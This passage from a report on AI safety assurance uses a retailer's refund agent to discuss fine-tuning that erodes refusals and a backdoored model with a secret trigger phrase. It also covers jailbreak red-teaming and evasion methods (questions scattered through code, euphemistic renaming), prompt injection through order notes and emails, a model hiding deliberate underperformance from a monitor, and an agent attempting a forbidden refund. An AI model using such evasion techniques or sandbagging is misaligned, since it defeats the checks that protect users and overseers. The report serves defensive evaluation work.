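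The provider can also mix examples of refusals into the training data. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca, this lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to around 20%, still nearly four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Raising the number of added examples from 250 to 1,000 did not clearly lower the rate further.

Testing the finished model gives better evidence because it doesn't require predicting which data will do harm. A hostile customer who fine-tunes the model can still defeat the test. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests in a normal test but to 63.3% when the request included a secret phrase. The retailer has no reason to hide anything, but its shoppers wrote half of every chat and could have planted text there. A contract that relies on re-testing should therefore also include an assumption about where the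 data came from.

### Safety after hostile fine-tuning

A provider that publishes a model's weights has to plan for the worst user. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Training that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. The team also trained versions to excel at biology and at hacking.

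Since refusals offered no protection against this attacker, the case for release rested largely on what the model was unable to do. In biology, many scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the attacker's version beat OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, on only one of OpenAI's own tests, and by one point. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well.

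Hostile training barely improved the model's hacking. The model failed every simulated network attack exercise unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the hostile versions did not reach High capability in either field.

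Such a guarantee is valuable because it covers what other people do to the weights, but it assumes a limit on their effort. Wallace and colleagues explain that a real attacker might do better than they did, because their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not add back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They defended the release partly on the grounds that another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. They warn that a series of releases justified this way, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

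The argument also works only for models that are weak enough, which rules out using it for Astra and cyberattacks.

### Knowledge the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of a model lastingly by removing text about it before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, and in the milder version they then used a small classifier to choose which of these to drop from the last stage of training. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models did about as well as the others on tests of general knowledge.

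O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. They withstood more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. An attacker could train for longer, since each run took only about 17 hours on two processors, but the researchers expect the scarcity of good training data to be a larger obstacle than computing time.

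In another experiment, closer to the retailer's situation, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that suppresses dangerous knowledge after pretraining, but did not change the filtered models' scores. Two models may therefore show equally little dangerous knowledge at release, even though harmless fine-tuning would bring it back in only one of them.

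Filtering fails when the knowledge is supplied in the context. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it successfully. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tried withstood hostile training combined with supplied text. They point out that a person with a search tool could find the same passage without the model, but a model might still help by explaining a passage that the person could not follow.

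The experiments tested factual knowledge in small models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Filtering does much less to prevent harmful behaviour. For instance, models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make harmful through fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can behave badly without any specific knowledge.

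OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had received the full amount. This result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because half the documents may still contain most of the facts. But it makes a provider's promise that it "filtered the data" nearly worthless by itself. The contract should state what the provider removed and how the model scored afterwards, with and without relevant documents in its context.

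### Which claims survive the support chats

Suppose the retailer uses the provider's fine-tuning service to train the model on 20,000 old chats. Claims that the model never saw certain material in training still hold if someone searches the chats for that material and finds none.

An inability claim still holds after the retailer fine-tunes the model if the provider's testers had already trained it harder and on more relevant data. Fine-tuning on conversations about late parcels is very unlikely to teach Model M more about hacking than its testers did. The contract should explicitly cover such fine-tuned versions, since the fingerprint in it identifies only the original model. But if the inability came from suppressing knowledge after pretraining, the claim no longer holds, because even harmless training can bring the knowledge back.

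All claims about behaviour lapse, including those about refusals, unauthorised payments and resistance to instructions hidden in order notes. Claims about monitorability also lapse, because the provider measured its monitor on the original model's reasoning. Support chats contain only replies, so training on them could change how much of its reasoning the model writes down before it answers.

Fine-tuning on ordinary chats probably carries a small risk of emergent misalignment, though the evidence is thin because most experiments used at least partly artificial data. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. A few rude replies among 20,000 chats should not matter much. But if the retailer's staff routinely misled customers about their right to a refund, the chats would resemble the narrow bad advice that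 caused misalignment in the experiments.

To restore the lapsed claims, the provider and the retailer would need at least these tests, on both the original and the fine-tuned model, with the same scaffold and the same judge:

1. The provider sends several hundred harmful requests, both in plain chat and with the refund tools connected, and reports the results by category.
2. The provider asks open questions like those of Betley and colleagues, once in ordinary form and once in the format of a support chat.
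3. The retailer runs refund cases with known right answers, including customers who insist and order notes that contain hidden instructions.
4. The retailer asks routine support questions, to see whether a worse score elsewhere reflects a general loss of ability.
5. Whoever runs the monitor measures again how much planted misbehaviour it catches.

The number of trials depends on the change that the testers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

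$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent trials of each model. A rise from 1% to 3% takes about 770. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500, so for rare events such as unauthorised payments the retailer would do better to set an absolute limit, such as 0.1%, and test only the fine-tuned model against it, which takes far fewer trials.

Passing the tests restores the claims only for the weights that were tested. The retailer would have to repeat the tests after training on next year's chats, or when the provider releases a new base model. It could avoid much of this work by leaving the weights unchanged and having the agent look up similar past chats as it answers. The provider's evidence would then at least apply to the model in use, and the retailer could concentrate on testing its own refund cases. But text written by past customers would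 enter the agent's context every day, and some of it might contain instructions meant for the agent.

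## Stating safeguard effectiveness as a claim others can use

Fine-tuning on old chats may weaken the model's refusals, but the provider's filters and account bans can still make it hard for the retailer's customers to get help with a weapon. The retailer needs to know how hard it is, but nobody could use a percentage from the provider, such as "our safeguards block 99% of attacks", in a safety argument.

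### What a percentage leaves out

The percentage of attacks that safeguards block depends on which attacks the provider tests. Suppose it tries 100 attacks and ten get through, so the safeguards block 90%. If it then adds 900 old attacks that every filter stops, the figure rises to 99%, although the same ten attacks still work. The figure also leaves out who the attackers are, how long they keep trying, and how long the result will hold.

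In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that filter a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model protected in the same way to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got all eight questions answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

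The public test was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not repair weaknesses while the test ran. Even so, the result gives a better idea than the 4.4% figure of how much effort from attackers the safeguards can withstand.

A claim that others can use would state that work directly. With invented figures, it might read:

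> From 1 to 31 January 2027, a person with little or no biology training and a budget under $30,000 must spend at least one week evading the safeguards for every ten requests on list L that the system answers as well as the unprotected model would. This claim applies to the provider's chat service while filters 3.2, account bans and daily repairs are in operation.

Let $E(r)$ be the time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get $r$ harmful requests answered. The guarantee is $E(r) \ge r/10$ weeks, so an attacker would spend at least ten weeks getting 100 answers, plus the time needed to use them.

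### Five steps, and a missing threshold

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out how a developer could arrive at such a claim:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers and the assumptions. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
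2. It lists the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful output, some keep attackers out of the system altogether, and others keep the first two kinds working over time.
3. It gathers evidence, for example from a red team, a group of testers who play the attackers. Outsiders should collect or check some of this evidence.
4. It plans regular retests, because people keep inventing jailbreaks.
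5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, writes down why, and shows the justification to outsiders for criticism.

A developer could follow all five steps and still not know whether ten weeks of effort is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lacks a way to measure effectiveness and a threshold on that measure for a given level of risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to supply both in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

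One example is a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot argue that the assistant lacks this ability. Instead, the developer trains the model to refuse, screens inputs and outputs with filters, checks users' identities, bans accounts, and pays for reports of jailbreaks. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the filters against newly found jailbreaks.

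### Measuring the effort

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the stages of one route to harm, and keep the set from the team that builds the safeguards. The red team then tries to get the system to answer the requests. It may word them however it likes, start with the easiest, search the internet for known jailbreaks and spend money on new ones. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

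The grading matters because a jailbreak can make the model's answer less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two disguising techniques to difficult science questions and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters this way may receive instructions that don't work.

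For each member of the red team, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this a safeguard evasion cost curve. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. The result is a cautious estimate only if the testers are better at evading safeguards than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues would therefore hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay large bonuses for success, and drop those who do much worse than the other testers. Testers should not own shares in the developer, since a successful attack could delay a product launch.

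Account bans need a separate test, because a tester who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open but tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to open a new account despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for methods that would be illegal to test. If a tester would have lost 12 accounts and each takes two days to replace, the total penalty is 24 days.

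This addition assumes that the provider can ban the individual attacker, which is doubtful when all of a retailer's shoppers share one account. It also assumes that no single trick defeats both the filters and the bans. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately, because ones that work alone can fail in combination.

The daily repairs raise a similar problem. A tester with a good jailbreak could get every request answered in one afternoon, before any repair. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer repair the test system after three answered requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. They justify this with an expert judgement that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. But an attacker could collect a hundred answers in a day and use them over several months, in which case the test would make the safeguards look stronger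 than they are.

### From effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues turn effort into risk with what they call an uplift model. Let $f(t)$ describe how much time attackers are willing to give to an attempt, and $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds. With $a$ attempts a year and damage $D$ from each success, the expected yearly harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The chance of success depends on what help the attacker has: $p_{\text{none}}$ without the assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}$ with the unprotected assistant, and $p_{\text{post}}$ with the protected one. The harm that the protected assistant adds is

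$$U = R(\text{post}) - R(\text{none}).$$

The printed formula for $R(\text{none})$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, but by the paper's definitions it should contain $p_{\text{none}}$. Anyone who copied the formula would subtract the risk posed by an unprotected assistant, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down at all would seem to make the world safer than having no assistant.

The evasion curve supplies the remaining piece. With the unprotected assistant, an attacker makes $Q$ requests per week, so $r$ requests take $r/Q$ weeks. Safeguards add $E(r)$ to reach the same point:

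$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Suppose attackers would make ten requests a week, and the contract's guarantee of one extra week per ten requests is exactly right. The safeguards then double the time needed. Twenty weeks with the protected assistant achieve as much as ten with the unprotected one. The other figures in this example are also invented:

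| Time the attacker will give | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 50% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 6 weeks | 30% | 1% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 20 weeks | 20% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| Average | | 1.15% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

The last column comes from the unprotected model's success rates at half the time, which are 0.4% at one week, 1.5% at three and 6% at ten. In the first row, 0.4% is worse than the 0.5% an attacker could manage without AI, so the table assumes that such a person gives up on the model. The formula doesn't allow for that choice. The average is

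$$0.5 \times 0.5\% + 0.3 \times 1.5\% + 0.2 \times 6\% = 1.9\%.$$

Safeguards thus reduce the uplift from 2.55 percentage points to 0.75. With four attempts a year and $500 million of damage from each success, the added harm falls from $51 million a year to $15 million. The developer can compare the $15 million with whatever limit it has set.

The model also shows why an average evasion time is not enough. Suppose half the attackers find a jailbreak immediately and the other half take long enough to keep the average the same. The fast half alone would contribute half of 2.55, or about 1.3 percentage points, which is well above 0.75. The contract should therefore state both how long a typical attacker takes and how many might be much faster.

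Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution, though too much caution could raise false alarms. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, which is not obviously cautious. If the assistant's availability increased the number of people who try each year from four to six, the protected assistant would add $34 million of expected harm, more than twice the earlier figure.

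### The argument as a whole

The safety case built on these measurements has four main claims:

- **C0:** The assistant does not increase the expected harm of a certain class above a threshold $T$.
- **C1:** The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- **C2:** While the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, help along that route keeps the risk below $T$.
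- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is available.

C1 rests on capability tests and expert judgement, and it greatly narrows the problem. If a model can also help trained attackers, or do most of the work itself, the calculation covers only part of the risk. C1 would therefore be hard to defend for Astra and cyberattacks.

C2 has three parts: the developer will correct the deployment within a month of noticing that risk is rising towards the threshold (C2.1), its evaluations give a cautious bound on the risk one month ahead (C2.2), and that bound is below $T$ (C2.3). Most of the evidence supports C2.2. That evidence covers the choice of requests, the skill of the red team, the separate test of bans and the assumptions of the uplift model.

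C2.2 also requires the model to behave the same way in tests as in use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues argued, in part, that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That argument is weaker now that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor. They also argued that a model is unlikely to have aims that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and Astra's results do not affect that point.

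C3 depends on the developer's commitments and on a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. C3 needs more support when a system has two owners, because the retailer might, without meaning harm, bypass a filter that slows down its agent.

### One month to respond

Safeguards can suddenly lose their value if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated a deployment in which attackers start at random times and the safeguards suddenly stop working. Attackers keep the progress they have made and continue at the faster, unprotected rate. In the invented example, someone ten weeks into a twenty-week attempt when the safeguards fail would have made as much progress as is possible in five weeks without safeguards. After another ten weeks, they would have made fifteen weeks' worth of unprotected progress, compared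 with ten if the safeguards had kept working.

In one simulation, it took three months from the appearance of the jailbreak for the risk to exceed the threshold. The developer is safe if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{correct}} < t_{\text{threshold}}.$$

If the developer needs one month to correct the problem and the risk becomes too high after three, it has at most two months to notice the problem. The correction might be a better filter or, if nothing else works, restricted access to the assistant. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. If it did, the risk would become too high sooner.

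Clymer and colleagues say the month is an arbitrary choice, but the reasoning gives the developer a way to set an expiry date. The developer's tests support a forecast for only a short period, so it must keep testing while people use the assistant. The sample contract therefore runs for one month, and the provider would have to renew it. The contract should also end early if testers find a new universal jailbreak or anyone changes the safeguards. The retailer needs to hear about either event promptly because it has no red team of its own to find the problem.

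A provider could renew the contract automatically while its tests stay within the agreed limits. But if the testing stops, the claim should lapse at the end of the month even if nobody has reported an attack.

### What the effort claim assumes

A provider may have measured $E(r)$ carefully and still find that the figure does not apply to the retailer's agent. The claim makes assumptions about every other part of the system:

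- **The model:** The unprotected model is no more capable than the tests found. If someone later gets better results from it, $p_{\text{pre}}$ was too low, and so was the estimate of risk. The weights are also the ones in the test.
- **The scaffold:** Every input and output passes through the filters, including tool results and messages between agents. If the scaffold splits a request into harmless-looking pieces, the filters must see enough of the pieces to recognise the whole.
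- **The deployment:** The attackers are novices with the stated budget, bans reach the people responsible, repairs run daily, and somebody has the authority to restrict access within a month.

Small faults in the surrounding software can break the second assumption. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one report that at first looked like a successful universal jailbreak. The classifier had recognised the harmful content, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault, so the retailer should ask for results from the whole system as it runs in practice.

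### What testers have measured

Sharma and colleagues' first large test was of an early version of the classifiers that Anthropic later opened to public attack. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten dangerous questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

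Attackers found other ways to get past later versions. Some scattered a forbidden question through computer code and told the model to put it together. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so a classifier that checked only the answer would not flag it. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that checks the answer together with the question. They then added a first stage that takes little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the main classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity.

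Their tests used eight target questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got more than five answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it did so for all eight:

| Safeguard | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
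| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the last system had been no better than the first, testers would have expected 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not. The systems also protected different models, and the questions changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. "None" in the table therefore means only that particular testers found none.

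The probe reads the internal activity of one particular model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A provider that replaced the model could keep an outside filter unchanged, but would have to check the probe again and probably retrain it. A safeguards module that relies on the probe would therefore depend on the model's exact weights, and the retailer's fine-tuning could affect it too.

The AI Security Institute has measured how much effort its experts need to jailbreak models from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a known jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

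This progress doesn't extend to every subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A provider that reports only the five-hour figure would mislead a retailer worried about fraud. For cyberattacks, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards that customers received.

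The uplift model shows that such figures may be of little use by themselves. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, further requests take almost no time, so $E(r)$ stops growing with $r$. Seven hours is less than 1% of a twenty-week attempt at 40 hours a week. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. If a novice needs twenty times as long, or three and a half working weeks, attackers in the invented example who have only two weeks would get nothing from the model, but the most patient ones would still have sixteen and a half weeks to use it freely. Linear interpolation between the example's success rates gives an uplift of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.75 when every ten requests take another week.

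Repairs and bans therefore matter because they can force attackers to repeat their work. Red teams may not face the same penalties. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's testers sending thousands of automated prompts to a system until it complied. A normal account might be banned before sending that many suspicious messages, which is a reason to measure bans as well as jailbreaks.

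A developer can also express effort as money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the requests in a field. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in every field cost $58, and in cybersecurity alone $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000. That figure assumes an attacker who makes little effort to adapt. It is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice attacker, so it does not rule out an attack by that novice.

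Differences in how hard models are to jailbreak also affect the baseline, $R(\text{none})$. If attackers can easily jailbreak an equally capable rival model, a new assistant adds little to what they can already do. Two providers with poor safeguards could each include the other's model in the baseline and report zero uplift, even though attackers would benefit from both. A contract should therefore state which other models the baseline includes.

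Attackers who adapt have beaten defences that passed fixed tests. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Threats for which the method fails

The calculation works best when an attacker needs many answers over weeks or months, because each request gives the safeguards another chance to work and the developer has time to respond. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make when a few requests are enough. A criminal might need only one or two answers to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. If six hours of jailbreaking produces those answers and the criminal can use them the same day, a plan to respond within a month would be too slow to prevent the attack.

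A threat with many routes is also difficult to test, because no list of requests will cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or closely resembles legitimate work. If attackers cannot get help with that, they probably cannot get help with the rest. This may work for some kinds of malicious software, but someone still has to justify the claim that the chosen task is the easiest.

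For harms that happen quickly, a developer may need an argument that doesn't rely on evasion time. It could restrict who can use the model, or help make the likely targets harder to attack. In the uplift model, better-defended targets reduce the damage $D$ or the chance of success, whether or not the safeguards hold.

The retailer's refunds belong in this category. A customer needs only one successful trick to receive money, and loses almost nothing if an attempt fails. A guarantee that the trick takes two hours to find would help the retailer little if the refund is worth $2,000, or if the customer then posts the trick online. A limit on how much the refund tool can pay would protect the retailer however quickly someone fools the model.

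## Arguing safety from permissions and tool restrictions

A limit on what the refund tool can pay relies on a general argument that makes no claim about what the model will output. It concerns only what the surrounding software will carry out:

> Whatever the model outputs, every action goes through a check that the model cannot alter, and the check allows only actions in a set $S$. No action in $S$ causes harm $H$. Therefore the agent cannot cause $H$.

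Let $E$ be the actions that the system carries out and $C_H$ the actions that cause the harm. Then

$$E \subseteq S \ \text{ and }\ S \cap C_H = \varnothing \quad\Rightarrow\quad E \cap C_H = \varnothing.$$

The logic is simple and holds for any model. The difficulty lies in four premises:

1. Every action passes the check. If the agent can also email the finance department and ask for a payment, some refunds will bypass it.
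2. The checker is sound, meaning that it never lets through an action outside $S$. A checker that compares amounts as text rather than as numbers would accept a refund of "1000" under a cap of "50", because 1 comes before 5.
3. The description of $S$ is correct. The refund tool must do what its documentation says and nothing more.
4. $H$ is a property of actions. Paying out money is an action, but misleading a customer may involve nothing except words. If the harm comes from a series of actions, such as many small refunds to one account, $S$ has to be a set of permitted sequences.

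### A bound on refunds

Suppose the retailer caps each refund at $50, allows the agent 20 refunds an hour, and has staff who can stop the agent within four hours of an alarm. The most it can lose before they stop it is

$$\$50 \times 20 \times 4 = \$4{,}000.$$

The retailer can check the three limits by reading a short program and testing the alarm, without anyone needing to know how the provider trained the model, how the support chats affected it, or whether a jailbreak is circulating. By contrast, it took 3,000 trials to support a behavioural claim that the failure rate was below 0.1%.

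These numbers depend on how the alarm and the refund counter work. The four hours start when the alarm sounds, so if it sounds two hours after the first wrong refund, the bound rises to $6,000. If it sounds only when the agent reaches 20 refunds in an hour, an attacker who takes 19 an hour may never set it off. A fixed daily budget in the payment software avoids this problem because it stops the refunds even if nobody notices anything wrong. The hourly limit should also apply to any rolling 60-minute period. If the counter resets at the start of each clock hour, the four hours from 12:30 to 16:30 touch five clock hours, which allows 100 refunds and a loss of $5,000. If the retailer runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own counter, the bound is $40,000.

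The bound covers money paid out through one tool in one incident. If staff restart the agent without fixing the weakness, the same trick can cost another $4,000. The bound also does not cover the harm done if the agent tells one customer another's address or assures someone that a damaged charger is safe to use. A second agent that issues store credit would need its own limit, as would any staff account whose password the first agent gave away.

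### Allowing only what the task needs

The retailer could set its limits in advance because it knew what the refund tool was for. Agents with more varied work need permissions that change with the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its current task requires. Their checker sits between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, and the checker blocks any call that no rule allows. In their main example, it works as follows:

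1. A user asks the agent to do what Alice's email about this week's tasks says. A language model turns this request into a first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The language model proposes a wider policy that allows reading mail and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. It does, so the policy needs approval.
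4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the language model narrows the policy to that recipient. Narrower policies take effect without approval.
5. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this fools the language model into proposing a wider policy, the checker blocks the email unless someone approves the change.

An automatic change from policy $P$ to $P'$ must satisfy $A(P') \subseteq A(P)$, where $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows. Shi and colleagues prove from this that the agent's permissions never grow without approval. This does not show that the agent cannot cause $H$, because the first policy may already allow too much and the approver may accept a bad change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on the policies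 being correct and complete, and that hand-written policies often are not.

Progent also assumes that the user is honest. The retailer's users are anonymous shoppers, and a policy based on a shopper's request could allow whatever refund the shopper asked for. The retailer would instead have to rely on Progent's handwritten rules, which no task-specific policy can override.

### Keeping untrusted text out of decisions

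A checker that receives only the tool call has no information about why the agent made it. A $40 refund to the right card looks the same whether the agent issued it because the parcel was lost or because of an instruction hidden in the order notes. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) deals with this by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. It uses two models so that untrusted data never enters the context of the model that plans (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

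For the retailer, the planning model would receive only trusted instructions and write a short program that looks up the order, finds out whether the parcel arrived, and pays if it did not. A second model, which has no tools, would read the order notes and report whether the parcel arrived. Other software would run the program and check each tool call based on where its data came from. Text hidden in the notes could not add a step to the program, but it could still make the second model falsely report that the parcel was lost. CaMeL therefore protects the choice of steps but does not guarantee that the data is true.

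Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python that keeps some of the language's awkward features, making it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. One records whether it comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines $x$ and $y$, the result is untrusted if either part is, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

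$$R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

The checker can then enforce two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and it may send information only to people on that information's list.

Applied simply, the first rule would stop most useful work as soon as the agent read an email, because all its later decisions would count as untrusted. To avoid this, Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The agent can forward the text without reading it. If the agent needs a fact from the text, a separate model without tools reads it and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Such an answer cannot carry an instruction, so a policy might allow it to influence a consequential action. However, the answer can still be false, and a false "yes" would be enough for a dishonest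 shopper to obtain $50.

Labels can fill one gap in the refund bound. If the retailer treats each chat reply as a message that only the current customer may read, the checker will stop a reply that contains another customer's address. The retailer would have to add this rule, because FIDES normally treats replies as harmless and checks only tool calls.

Costa and colleagues prove that their checker can stop direct flows of information but not indirect ones. For example, if an agent transfers a customer to a human only when the account carries a fraud warning, a customer who knows this learns about the warning from the transfer, although no labelled data has left the system. To prevent such leaks too, the checker would have to forbid almost every visible action after the agent had read something private.

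### Rules about the order of actions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call against the calls that came before it. The researchers tested it partly on a simulated shop. The shop's rules require the agent to identify the customer before opening an order, to open only that customer's orders, and to send refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the payment, although its instructions contained the refund rule.

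Agent-C adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and uses a solver to check whether the record can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complied before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. The proof applies to the rules as encoded, and it assumes the shop's software correctly reports which payment method the customer used.

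*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which expresses such rules as contracts with an assumption and a guarantee. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised limit. ContrAgent reports which of the two failed, which would be useful if one firm ran the policy service and another ran the agent. In the paper's example, where refunds need approval and may not exceed $42, ContrAgent blocks an approved refund of $50 before any money moves. It relies on the agent's software to report every event, so a missing report could leave a count too low.

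Checkers of this kind are better at preventing a wrong step than at ensuring a necessary one. If a rule requires a confirmation after every refund, the agent does not break it until the conversation ends without a confirmation, and by then the agent has already paid the refund.

### The cost in completed tasks

On published tests, these restrictions cost surprisingly little:

| System and test | Effect on safety | Effect on completed tasks |
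|---|---|---|
| Progent, on hidden instructions in an agent's data (AgentDojo) | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same |
| FIDES, on AgentDojo | Stopped every attack, given suitable policies | 8% more than a simple agent under policy checks, using GPT-4o |
| Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on ordinary tasks in the simulated shop | Tasks in which the agent kept the rules rose from 93.0% to 100% | Rose from 76.5% to 80.5% |
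| ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in seven customer-service fields (SOPBench) | Forbidden requests blocked rose from 32% to 98% | Fell from 91% to 90% |

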